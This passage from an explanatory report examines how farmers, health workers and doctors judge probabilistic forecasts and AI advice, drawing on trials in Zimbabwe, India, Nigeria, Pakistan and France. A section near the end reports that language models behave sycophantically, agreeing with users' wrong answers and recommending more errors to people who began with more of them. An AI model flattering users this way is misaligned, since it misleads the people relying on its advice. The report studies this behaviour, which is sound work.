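The forecast removed maize's usual advantage but did not make it a bad choice. A family with no other income should have planted millet, since maize would leave it with nothing half the time. A family with a salary could reasonably have planted maize, or some of each. Only a farmer who believed drought was certain would have thought maize worthless.

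### Whether farmers with little schooling can use probabilities

Many Zimbabwean farmers understood the 1997 forecast to mean no rain at all. That might suggest that probabilities are too difficult for people with little schooling and agents should simply tell them what to plant.

Patt's team had almost 100 subsistence farmers from seven communities bet on a modified roulette wheel, according to his Tudor Rose article. At first the wheel was half red and half green, and a winning bet paid 2 dollars on red and 3 on green. Green was always the better bet, even for a cautious player, but almost everyone bet on red at least once in five rounds. The farmers then bet on maize or millet for ten rounds. The researchers varied how much of the wheel stood for good rains, and the farmers changed their bets with the odds. When they went back to red and green, almost half chose green in all five rounds.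 Close to 60 percent of women did so, and just over 30 percent of men.

More than half the farmers were therefore still making mistakes at the end. The experiment also had no group that skipped the planting rounds, so it cannot show whether those rounds helped or farmers just needed more time with the wheel. Still, they improved considerably in a single session.

Researchers in the Indian state of Telangana used beans to record farmers' beliefs about when the monsoon would arrive. The heads of the farming households averaged about six years of education. Farmers laid out ten beans to show when the monsoon had arrived in the past ten years, then moved them to show when they expected it that year. Among farmers who received no forecast, those who expected a later monsoon went on to plant less land and spend less on it, so the beans seem to have captured beliefs that farmers acted on.

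Farmers may struggle more with reading than with probability. According to the UN Development Programme's *Malawi* (2023), an account of a forecast-training programme, illiteracy could make it much harder for farmers to understand forecasts and recommendations. That is a good reason to convey uncertainty with beans, wheels or voice calls rather than remove it from the message.

### Explaining the forecast in person

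Patt, Suarez and Gwata (2005), in *Effects of seasonal climate forecasts and participatory workshops among subsistence farmers*, went on to study what Zimbabwean farmers did with real forecasts. From 2000 to 2004, they held a workshop before each growing season in four communities, with about 50 farmers at each. The workshops followed much the same order:

1. Farmers discussed the previous season's forecast, the rain that came, and which crops had done well.
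2. They described what local signs, such as those their families had long used, suggested about the coming season.
3. The researchers presented the new forecast, answered questions about it, and used local records to translate the probabilities into amounts of rain.
4. Extension agents discussed which varieties to plant and when.

The first step matters because it let farmers check the forecasters' record before hearing the next prediction.

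Radio stations broadcast the same forecast, so the researchers could compare farmers who attended a workshop with farmers who only heard the forecast elsewhere. In two communities, the workshop attendees were unusually good farmers, which ruled out a fair comparison. In the other two, most attendees reported changing a decision because of the forecast, compared with roughly 10 percent of farmers who heard it elsewhere. In the Tudor Rose article, Patt puts the difference at a factor of five.

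The researchers also surveyed 495 households about their 2003 and 2004 harvests and compared each harvest with the same farmer's past ones. By this measure, farmers who had used the forecast did 9.4 percent better over the two years than those who had not. The advantage was 18.7 percent in 2004 but only 3.6 percent in 2003, and the 2003 difference could easily be chance.

Comparing farmers with their own past harvests helps separate the effect of the forecast from the skill of farmers who always do well. It does not account for farmers who were already improving for some other reason, and farmers were not randomly assigned to use the forecast. The workshops also combined an explanation of uncertainty with planting advice and a chance to question the experts, any of which could have persuaded people to act.

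### Good news and bad news in Telangana

*Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial that is better evidence of selective reliance. In 2022 the researchers offered farmers in 100 villages a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive, and farmers in 50 others insurance against a late monsoon. Another 100 villages were the control group. An early monsoon means a longer growing season, which is especially valuable for cotton.

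Staff from a well-known crop research institute visited the farmers about a month before the rains. They explained that the forecast had been right to within a week in 37 of the past 50 years, including all of the last ten, and gave the farmers a sheet with its record. The forecast was for the rains to start between June 11 and 19, followed by a dry spell and then continuous rain after June 29.

The monsoon was average, so the same forecast was good news for farmers who had expected the rains later and bad news for those who had expected them earlier. The researchers asked farmers what they expected before giving them the forecast, and compared each group with control farmers who had expected the same.

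| Change compared with similar control farmers | Bad news | Neutral news | Good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | −22% | No clear change | +21% |
| Spending on farming | About −10%, uncertain | No clear change | +31% |
| Crop output | −25% | No clear change | +22%, uncertain |
| Index of household welfare (standard deviations) | +0.14 | 0.00 | +0.05, uncertain |

Farmers with good news were also 33 percent more likely to plant cash crops.

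Comparison with the insurance group shows that farmers were not just responding to the attention. Among farmers who had expected an early monsoon, an offer of insurance raised farm investment by 0.18 standard deviations, while the forecast lowered it by 0.08, though the second figure is imprecise. Both groups were visited and offered something useful, but only the forecast gave these farmers a reason to invest less.

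Better decisions did not always raise profits. The forecast was right about the timing, but heavy floods in July destroyed crops. Farmers who had received good news had planted more valuable crops, so they lost about $200 more than similar control farmers, and their profits ended up roughly unchanged. Among farmers who escaped the floods, those with good news earned an estimated $498 more. A researcher looking only at overall profits could have concluded that farmers were wrong to trust the forecast.

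The trial can't show whether the accuracy figures made any difference, because every farmer who was offered the forecast heard them. On average, these farmers' expectations moved about two and a half days closer to the forecast than those of the control group, which were about ten days away from it. That might mean farmers sensibly treated the forecast as fallible, or that some ignored it. The two accuracy figures also point to different levels of trust. A forecast with a 74 percent chance of being right each year would be right ten years in a row only about 5 percent of the time, so either the forecast had improved or the last ten years were lucky. Researchers could test the effect of the accuracy figures by giving some villages the forecast with them and others the forecast alone.

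Some evidence suggests that farmers learn for themselves how accurate a forecast is. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) cites research by Rosenzweig and Udry on Indian forecasts of total monsoon rainfall, which are more accurate in some regions than in others. In the regions with more accurate forecasts, farmers invested more at planting time after a favourable forecast. This is close to calibrated reliance, although the study was not a randomized trial and the farmers had years of experience to learn from.

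The Commission, a group based at the University of Chicago that promotes such forecasts, also reports that farmers changed their behaviour in five of six randomized trials. In Pakistan, for example, they were less likely to irrigate or spray pesticide when forecasters expected heavy rain. The exception was a trial of a service in Maharashtra, India, that sent up to a hundred messages a month about weather, prices and crops. Farmers may not have noticed the forecasts among the other messages.

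### Agents who teach with rainfall graphs

Participatory Integrated Climate Services for Agriculture (PICSA), a training method from the University of Reading, teaches farmers to use probability. *Putting farmers at the centre of climate information services* describes how farmers meet trainers well before the season and study graphs of local rainfall and temperature going back as far as 70 years. They compare the graphs with their own memories, look for crops that suit the local climate, and learn to calculate the chance of suitable conditions.

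A farmer can work out the chance of enough rain mostly by counting years on the graph. If a maize variety needs 600 millimetres of rain and 21 of the 30 years had at least that much, the chance is 70 percent. A hardier variety that needs only 450 millimetres might have had enough in 27 of the 30 years, or 90 percent. The farmer can then decide whether the first variety's bigger harvest is worth the extra risk.

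In Malawi, the university trained extension agents, who trained lead farmers. The Green Climate Fund Independent Evaluation Unit's *Impact evaluation report for FP002* (2022) covers 397 lead farmers, comparing those who took the course in 2018 with similar farmers in districts that had not yet received it. Trained farmers were 30 to 36 percentage points more likely to have changed something about their crops, roughly double the comparison group's rate. UNDP also reports that yields were higher and that farmers did less casual work on other people's farms. Doing such work is a sign of poverty in Malawi.

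The share of farmers who used seasonal forecasts to plan their farming rose by only 4 to 6 percentage points, from about 2 percent. Most of the changes in crops therefore probably had another cause, perhaps the historical graphs or the agents' advice about crops. A district official told UNDP that farmers who had been hard to convince were now switching to hybrid seed. These farmers may have worked out that hybrids suited their rainfall, or agents may have used the sessions to promote seed they already favoured.

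The evaluation cannot settle this, because it did not test whether farmers could work out a probability or whether the crops they chose matched their local odds. It also compared similar farmers instead of assigning them at random. The results cover only lead farmers, who in other programmes have often learned a good deal without changing what their neighbours do.

### AI monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

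In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, with weekly updates. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that produced them. It combines two AI weather models, one from Google and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with 124 years of Indian rainfall records. The two models came from a comparison of six in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026). For each area, the system estimates the chance that continuous rain will begin in each of the next four weeks.

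The AI models were not good enough alone. Google's was overconfident, meaning that the rains came less often than its high probabilities implied, and more than a week ahead the models were not reliably better than what a farmer could already guess. A farmer who sees no rain by late June knows that the monsoon has yet to start. In one region, this is still the case on June 26 in about 21 percent of years, and the monsoon starts in the following week in about 9 percent of years. If it has not started by June 26, the chance that it will start in the next week is therefore 9 divided by 21, or roughly 42 percent. Aitken and colleagues built this reasoning into the system and also used it as the baseline for judging their forecasts. The combined forecasts were about 15 percent better than this baseline on a standard accuracy score one week ahead, and the improvement shrank as the lead time grew.

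The messages gave probabilities because farmers differ in how much risk they can bear. A 30 percent chance that early rain will give way to a dry spell may be too much for a family that depends on one crop, but acceptable to a family with another income. A message that only says whether to expect the monsoon after two weeks leaves out the information these families need to make different choices. A clear instruction is easier to follow, and would do no harm if everyone's circumstances were the same.

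It is less clear what farmers understood from the messages. Precision Development (PxD), the non-profit behind Ama Krushi, led their design and tested several versions with farmers. Aitken and colleagues report that one aim was to make the probabilities easier to understand, but the announcement by PxD (2025) calls the messages clear and timely without quoting one. PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that an earlier pilot in Telangana gave a nine-day range for the monsoon's arrival. That pilot also sent rainfall forecasts to other states. In a phone survey afterward, 90 percent of farmers called the information useful for planting decisions, which measures their satisfaction rather than their understanding of the odds.

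The forecasts did well in a difficult year. The monsoon reached southern India early, then stopped moving north for about three weeks, and the system predicted the pause. Delivery was less reliable. Of the 28 areas that received forecasts, each about 200 kilometres across, seven got their first message after the rains had started by the researchers' definition, and another five got one message that was one to three days late. The researchers left these late forecasts out of their accuracy figures because the model was not at fault, but a farmer who received one could not have known that.

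The programme cost about 2.7 cents per farmer, according to the Innovation Commission. Michael Kremer, an economist who co-founded PxD and helped design the forecasts, estimates that it probably earned farmers more than $100 for every dollar spent. That return would require an average benefit of $2.70 per farmer, and four trials of other forecasting services found gains of $5 to $141. The estimate is plausible, but it depends on a text message with an AI forecast helping about as much as those services did.

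PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a phone survey of 2,058 farmers for a randomized comparison in the state of Odisha. About half the farmers were in areas where the state government added recorded voice calls to the text messages. The academic registration, *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* (Harigaya, 2025), lists farmers' understanding of probabilities among the outcomes. Neither entry gives results. Since both groups were supposed to receive the texts, the comparison will show what voice calls add, but not whether farmers do better with an AI forecast than without one, or with probabilities than with a single date.

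Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should judge forecasts by whether farmers change their decisions, because a flood or a pest can spoil the harvest after a good decision. The Telangana floods support this argument, but it holds only if farmers understand the forecast. In 1997, many of the Zimbabwean farmers who changed their decisions did so because they had heard that drought was certain. A trial therefore needs to measure understanding as well as action.

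### A Nigerian trial of a chatbot that explains risk

A trial in northern Nigeria is set up to measure both. Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026), in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, registered it in June for the maize and wheat research centre CIMMYT. It covers 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages, all of which can use an AI chatbot on the messaging app Telegram in their own language. A lottery divided the villages into four groups of 60:

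1. The first group's chatbot recommends a type and amount of fertilizer, explains when and how to apply it, and gives a single estimate of the return.
2. The second group's chatbot also explains how much harvests and prices might vary, and what that means for profit.
3. The third group has the second group's chatbot and a short video about risk and how to ask the chatbot about it.
4. The fourth group has the second group's chatbot and plays an investment game for money, in which farmers choose how much fertilizer to buy, see what they earn, and get a nudge to ask the chatbot about the odds.

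The second chatbot might lead to different decisions. Suppose fertilizer costs 40,000 naira and adds 90,000 naira to the value of the harvest in 60 percent of years and 10,000 in the rest. The first chatbot might report an average profit of 18,000 naira. The second would add that the farmer loses 30,000 naira in two years out of five, which a family in debt may be unable to afford.

| Groups compared | What the comparison would show |
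|---|---|
| Second and first | Whether farmers decide differently when the advice includes risks |
| Third and second | Whether a video helps them use that advice |
| Fourth and second | Whether practice with real money helps them use it |
| Fourth and third | Whether practice works better than a video of similar content |

The last comparison is the most useful for anyone designing an AI course, because a video is much cheaper to repeat than a game. The Zimbabwean roulette experiment gives some reason to expect the game to do better. But every group has the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether farmers are better off with one.

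The trial runs until December 2027, and the registry entry gives no results. Chamberlin and colleagues plan to measure spending on fertilizer, yields, profits, trust in the advice and understanding of risk. Total spending won't show who decided well, so it would help to check whether spending falls on plots where fertilizer is risky and rises where it is fairly safe.

The chatbot explains the risks from weather and prices, but not the risk of its own mistakes. A farmer could learn from it that fertilizer loses money in two years out of five without learning how often the chatbot gets such figures wrong. With a long record of weather forecasts, anyone can check their accuracy by counting how often rain followed a forecast of 40 percent. None of the four groups in Nigeria is due to receive a similar record for the chatbot.

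## What AI training does to the judgement of health workers and doctors

Another team, in the northern Nigerian city of Kano, warned health workers that an AI system's advice could be wrong and then recorded which advice they took. Researchers in Pakistan tested doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

### A second opinion in two Nigerian clinics

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 21 community health extension workers at two private clinics between January and May 2025. The workers had a three-year diploma. The AI was a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, with instructions to give short, practical feedback as a supervising physician would. All 660 patients went through much the same steps:

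1. A health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions.
2. The AI system suggested changes, and the worker could revise the plan or leave it alone. The researchers had trained the workers to treat the suggestions as possibly flawed and to adopt only those they agreed with.
3. A physician examined the patient independently, wrote a separate plan and provided the actual treatment.
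4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.
5. Usually by the next day, the physician rated the worker's original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

The workers' plans did not affect anyone's care, so a bad suggestion could not hurt a patient. Because a software error spoiled the order of the ratings in the first few weeks, the researchers used only the ratings from the 491 later visits.

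The workers liked the AI and said after 95 percent of visits that it had helped them provide better care. They changed prescriptions for 54 percent of patients, diagnoses for 41 percent and tests for 33 percent. They reported an AI error after only 0.5 percent of visits, perhaps because each report meant extra paperwork. When they left the study, 10 of 18 agreed that the advice had contained errors, yet 17 of 19 said they trusted it.

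The physicians who had seen the same patients noticed little improvement. They found something wrong with the treatment in 64 percent of the original plans, and the AI's advice lowered this by less than one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. Diagnoses did not improve. The revised plans were 2.5 percentage points less likely to omit a medicine the patient needed, but tests of no clinical use rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. For half the patients, the physicians judged the two plans equally harmful, and for the rest they preferred the revised plan only slightly more often than the original.

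The changes in laboratory testing were also mixed. After the AI's advice, workers dropped about 30 malaria tests, which was mostly sensible because it was the dry season and under 3 percent of patients had malaria. They also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, which found one case of each. At the rates in the study's wider screening, the same number of tests given to randomly chosen patients would have found about three cases of anaemia and perhaps one infection.

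Only one of the dropped malaria tests would have been positive. The AI had told the worker to confirm a positive test before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug. Since the AI was right, a course on its mistakes would not have prevented this.

### Why two groups of reviewers disagreed

Academic physicians from Kano also reviewed the written plans for 59 patients, with two reviewers for each. The researchers had picked patients whose original plan the on-site physician considered especially harmful, or whose two plans the physician had rated very differently. The academics saw much more improvement:

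| Effect of AI advice (percentage points) | On-site physicians | Academic reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any treatment error | −3.6, uncertain | −15.8 |
| Plans that risked short-term harm | −5.0, uncertain | −12.5 |
| Plans that risked long-term harm | −6.5, uncertain | −8.4 |

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because there were so few patients. A manual check suggested that much of the rest concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI often led workers to act on it, and the academics valued this more than the on-site physicians did. The academics had more training and may have been better at foreseeing strokes and heart disease. The on-site physicians had met the patients, and may have doubted that treatment would work or that blood pressure was why the patient had come.

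Abaluck and colleagues do not determine which group was right. They instructed the AI to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient had signs of a serious heart condition, yet the sample response they publish begins with a patient's blood pressure. If the academics were right, patients would have benefited when the AI failed to follow its instructions.

Reviews of written records have a more general weakness. If a worker never asks about a symptom, it will be missing from the record that both the AI and the reviewer use, and advice that makes a plan fit that record will look good to the reviewer. The academics in Kano also had the on-site physician's notes and the test results, which should have reduced the problem. The problem may be more serious in the study by Korom and colleagues (2025) at Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic company that coached its staff to use an AI tool.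 Abaluck and colleagues point out that this study also judged quality by retrospective review. If the coaching led staff to write fuller notes, it could have raised the ratings more than it improved care.

### How well the Nigerian workers chose

The AI recommended 3.76 changes per patient. The researchers used another model, GPT-5, to label whether each change would bring the worker's plan closer to the on-site physician's, and whether the worker had made it. Those labels are enough to calculate discrimination, the share of good advice followed minus the share of bad:

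| Recommendations per patient | Closer to the physician's plan | Not closer |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the AI | 1.980 | 1.777 |
| Followed by the worker | 0.739 | 0.531 |
| Share followed | 37% | 30% |

Discrimination was therefore about 7 percentage points. The "not closer" column includes some changes with no clear direction, such as replacing one drug the physician had not prescribed with another. Without those changes, workers followed 34 percent of the bad advice, and discrimination was about 4 points.

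The workers were sceptical and turned down two-thirds of the advice, but they were barely selective about which advice they turned down. They may have been sceptical partly because they wrote their own plan first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred to an AI system more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The warning that the advice might be flawed may also have made the workers more sceptical, but they all received it, so the trial cannot show what difference it made.

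The workers chose better on some subjects than others. The same calculation gives a discrimination of 15 points for prescriptions and 19 for care instructions, but only 6 for laboratory tests. They followed only 22 percent of suggestions to record more about the patient's history or condition, although 63 percent of those suggestions would have brought their notes closer to the physician's.

Because the workers turned down so much advice, their plans moved less towards the physician's than if they had accepted all of it. Accepting everything would have produced 1.98 changes per patient towards the physician's plan and 1.32 away from it, a net gain of 0.66, compared with 0.30 from the workers' own choices. This comparison is rough because a tip about drinking water counts the same as a change of antibiotic, and accepting everything would also have led to more unnecessary tests.

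Agreement with a physician is an imperfect standard. The on-site physicians and the academics agreed barely more often than by chance on whether a plan risked short-term harm. When the physician was wrong, good advice counts as bad. GPT-5 will also have mislabelled some recommendations. Random mistakes of either kind make discrimination look lower than it is, so the true figure may be somewhat above 7 points.

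Some of the AI's bad advice came from the workers' notes. When the researchers gave the AI the physician's description of each patient instead, its advice on tests improved, but its advice on prescriptions hardly changed. The AI still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. Teaching workers to take a better history would therefore improve the AI's advice a little.

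*Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025), a presentation of the trial, adds that these workers were better trained than average and knew that nobody would carry out their plans. For example, they did not face a patient demanding a malaria drug after a negative test. The trial also used an older AI. Current models are much more capable and would probably give bad advice less often, which would improve the plans even if workers became no better at choosing which advice to follow.

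### How India's ASHAs respond to a chatbot's voice

India has about a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), village women who do similar work with only a few weeks of training. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier research by Okolo and colleagues, who found that ASHAs knew little about AI and often assumed it could not be wrong. Simple pictures meant to explain an AI system's predictions led to widespread misunderstanding.

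In August 2024, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, 2026) showed 61 ASHAs in Rajasthan mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations with a chatbot and asked whether they would follow its advice. The questions came mostly from the ASHAs' official training, and half the chatbot's answers were wrong. None of the ASHAs had used this kind of chatbot before.

On questions with a clear official answer, such as when to give a vaccine, the ASHAs followed 85 percent of the correct advice and 59 percent of the wrong advice, a difference of 26 points. On harder questions, such as what to do when a family opposes a hospital birth, the difference was 24 points.

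The way the chatbot presented its advice had a large effect that these averages don't show. Some ASHAs saw plain information, while others saw the same advice presented as a statistic about other ASHAs, a story about a fellow ASHA, or a guideline from the health department.

| Chatbot's voice | Correct advice followed (clear questions) | Wrong advice followed (clear questions) | Discrimination (clear questions) | Discrimination (hard questions) |
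|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain information | 82% | 56% | 26 points | 32 points |
| Statistic about other ASHAs | 87% | 57% | 30 points | −9 points |
| Story about a fellow ASHA | 75% | 90% | −15 points | −6 points |
| Health department guideline | 90% | 9% | 81 points | 82 points |

When the advice came as a story about a colleague, the ASHAs accepted nearly all the wrong answers. They also liked this version best, choosing it in 53 of 61 comparisons. They chose the health department version in only 11 comparisons. A programme that selected its chatbot by user preference would have picked the version whose mistakes users were least likely to catch.

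Wadhwa and colleagues conclude from interviews that the official tone made ASHAs slow down and compare the advice with what they had learned. Errors worded in that tone may also have been easier to recognise, because an ASHA can know that the health department does not tell her to stop recommending hospital births, whereas she cannot rule out that a colleague has stopped.

The groups were small, and the 9 percent in the table represents one wrong answer accepted out of about 11, but the difference between 9 and 90 percent is too large to dismiss as chance. The result is a warning for extension, because an agent who reads out a chatbot's answer delivers it in a similarly familiar voice.

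The ASHAs were better than the Nigerian workers at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though they had no training in AI. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but one likely reason is that the wrong answers contradicted things the ASHAs had studied. Knowing the subject may protect people from an AI system's mistakes as much as knowing about AI does.

### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

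Doctors know much more medicine than ASHAs, but they also make mistakes through automation bias, accepting a machine's output without the checking it needs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, who read mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

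In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan tested 58 doctors who had learned about such mistakes. The doctors had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers. Each doctor worked through up to six written cases with the usual reference sources, and a randomly chosen group could also consult a language model.

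Doctors with the AI scored 71 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43 percent for those without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). The AI alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. But according to LUMS, the university where Qazi works, doctors outperformed the AI in 31 percent of cases, which contained warning signs or other context that the AI seems to have missed. Doctors who could recognise those cases and follow the AI in the others would have outscored it overall.

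In a 2024 American trial, access to a language model made much less difference. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with the model scored 76 percent and doctors without it 74 percent. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had far more room to improve, since those without AI scored only 43 percent. They had all taken the training course, so the trial measures the effect of access to AI among trained doctors and cannot show whether the course contributed to the larger gain.

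### What the 14-point drop measures

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a second trial by Qazi's team, with 44 doctors who had taken the same kind of course. Half received ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases, with deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of them, and the other half received recommendations without errors. Doctors could ignore the recommendations, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent in each group consulted them.

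Doctors scored 84.9 percent on average without the planted errors and 73.3 percent with them, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. The paper attributes this drop to automation bias and concludes that even trained doctors are vulnerable to it.

That conclusion is less secure than it sounds because the comparison group had error-free AI advice and no group worked without AI. The 14-point gap is therefore the difference between getting six good recommendations and getting three. It does not show that doctors with faulty advice did worse than they would have done without AI.

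The results also don't show that the doctors accepted the errors. Suppose every doctor had spotted all three errors, ignored the advice and solved those cases unaided. In the first trial, access to AI raised scores by 27.5 points per case. Losing that benefit in half the cases would lower the average score by 13.75 points, almost exactly the reported drop. This calculation is rough, because the two trials involved different doctors and scores were higher in the second, but it means that a drop of this size could occur without automation bias.

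Some automation bias is still likely. The mammogram experiment also compared good advice with bad, but the loss of help alone does not easily explain a fall to 20 percent accuracy. A third group of Pakistani doctors, working on the same cases without AI, would have made the result much clearer. If the doctors with faulty advice had scored below that group on the three altered cases, that would have shown that the advice misled them.

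### Studies that varied the training

To find out what AI training does, researchers need to give it to some people and not to others. Some studies have come closer to this than the Pakistani trials did, but their participants were school pupils and members of the public, so the results may not hold for health workers.

The least encouraging study is Puppart and Aru (2025), *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned students in their last year of high school to a control group or to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Students followed 52.1 percent of the wrong recommendations, and the text did not reduce this. A summary on the University of Warwick's website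 adds that students who read the text ignored more of the correct recommendations. If so, the text made them worse at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones.

A longer and more practical lesson did better in France. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15, some of whom attended a two-hour workshop. In the workshop, pupils learned why language models make mistakes, and practised predicting whether a question would get a useful answer, checking the answer and asking again. Two days later, all 116 pupils used a chatbot for six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested question, and half of the questions left out important information.

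| Pupils | Good questions accepted | Poor questions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 points |
| Without it | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 points |

The workshop group seems to have been more selective, although the gap between the two differences could be due to chance. Other results were clearer. After using a poor question, workshop pupils asked a follow-up 59 percent of the time, against 28 percent for the others. In the workshop group, how well pupils judged the chatbot's answers also depended more on the quality of the question. Workshop pupils' final scores were modestly higher.

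The study was quasi-experimental because the school timetable determined which classes attended the workshop. The main analysis also leaves out 27 pupils who attended but missed the test. Even so, the contrast with the high school text fits the results for Chinese rice farmers, who learned from guidance in the field but not from classroom teaching. Pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI did not reliably predict their behaviour, which is a reason to test AI courses with tasks instead of surveys.

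People can also cause the AI mistakes that they later fail to notice. Language models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users even when the users are wrong. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 adults rank items by their usefulness for survival, discuss the ranking with a chatbot and then revise it. The chatbot recommended more wrong items to people whose first ranking contained more of them.

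In an experiment by Koyuturk and colleagues, everyone watched a short video about AI and sycophancy. Participants were then randomly assigned either general tips on writing questions or specific tips to keep their own opinion out of the question, ask for criticism and request evidence. The specific tips made the chatbot less likely to repeat a wrong item in the same position, but it carried over about as many wrong items as before. Neither kind of training produced more accurate final rankings. The experiment had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the video helped.

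An extension agent can apply this by describing the spots on a leaf to the chatbot before naming a disease. "What causes these spots?" gives the chatbot less to agree with than "This is rust, isn't it?" The experiment suggests that this habit is worth teaching but will not be enough on its own.

### Help with the case at hand

General warnings have the same weakness as general lessons. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, describes a randomized experiment in which 400 people answered reasoning and estimation questions with AI help. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words with high model uncertainty, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. The review concludes that warnings change people's awareness more easily than their behaviour. Making advice harder to use can change how much people rely on it without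 helping them recognise bad advice.

Sources seem a more promising aid, since a user can check them. But in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), advice with a supporting citation made 46 doctors more trusting and less selective. When a doctor's first answer differed from the AI's, the results were:

| AI's advice | Switched to correct advice | Switched to wrong advice | Discrimination |
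|---|---|---|---|
| Without a supporting citation | 34% | 8% | 26 points |
| With a supporting citation | 77% | 65% | 12 points |

The AI still raised the doctors' accuracy overall, from 71 to 83 percent. The researchers did not assign citations at random, so other factors may also have made the cited advice more persuasive. But a course that teaches people to look for a source could have a similar effect, unless it also teaches them to read the source and check whether it fits the patient.

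Qazi's team had more success with a signal about each case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained to use AI received advice on six cases from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Their diagnostic scores were 7.6 points higher than the other doctors' (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

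This comparison is cleaner than the one behind the 14-point drop because both groups faced the same errors. It cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light, but the traffic light is the more likely cause, since only it showed doctors which recommendations to doubt. However, the doctors may not have become better judges of AI. The traffic light averaged the assessments of three other language models, so the doctors may have followed a second system that was right more often. If all three models had made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would have been green for a wrong diagnosis.

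## How AI advice differs from the technologies extension agents have carried

Qazi's team tested its traffic light on ChatGPT-5.1, so doctors who use a later model can't assume that the traffic light would help them as much. Agents who teach farmers about seed or fertilizer rarely have this problem, because the product stays much the same for years. Because of other differences, judging AI by the evidence on older technologies would lead us to expect too much of it in some ways and too little in others.

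### Limits that go out of date

Genuine urea stays 46 percent nitrogen from year to year, so an agent can teach farmers about it once. AI models change much faster. Google released four in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models.

One of Artificial Analysis' tests asks factual questions on a broad range of topics. The firm takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures the share on which the model guessed instead of declining to answer. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for its successor Carbon, and 50 percent for leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported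 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

A rate of 59 percent doesn't mean that 59 percent of a model's answers are wrong, because it leaves out the questions the model got right. For the two Google models, the October results work out roughly as follows:

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Mostly declined | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
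| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |

Carbon answered more questions correctly than Argon, but the answers it gave were slightly more likely to be wrong. Someone teaching people how far to trust Argon would have had to revise the lesson within a month.

The figure also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's rate at 15 percent in September, before the firm updated its questions. Some model updates also make performance worse on particular tasks. On one set of coding questions, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts.

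These tests are a poor guide to how often a farm chatbot is wrong, but they show how quickly an estimate of its error rate can go out of date. Outdated warnings or reassurances can lead farmers to ignore answers that have become good or follow answers that have become worse. Rules that don't depend on the model stay useful longer. For example, a farmer who always compares a pesticide dose with the label can catch a wrong dose from any chatbot.

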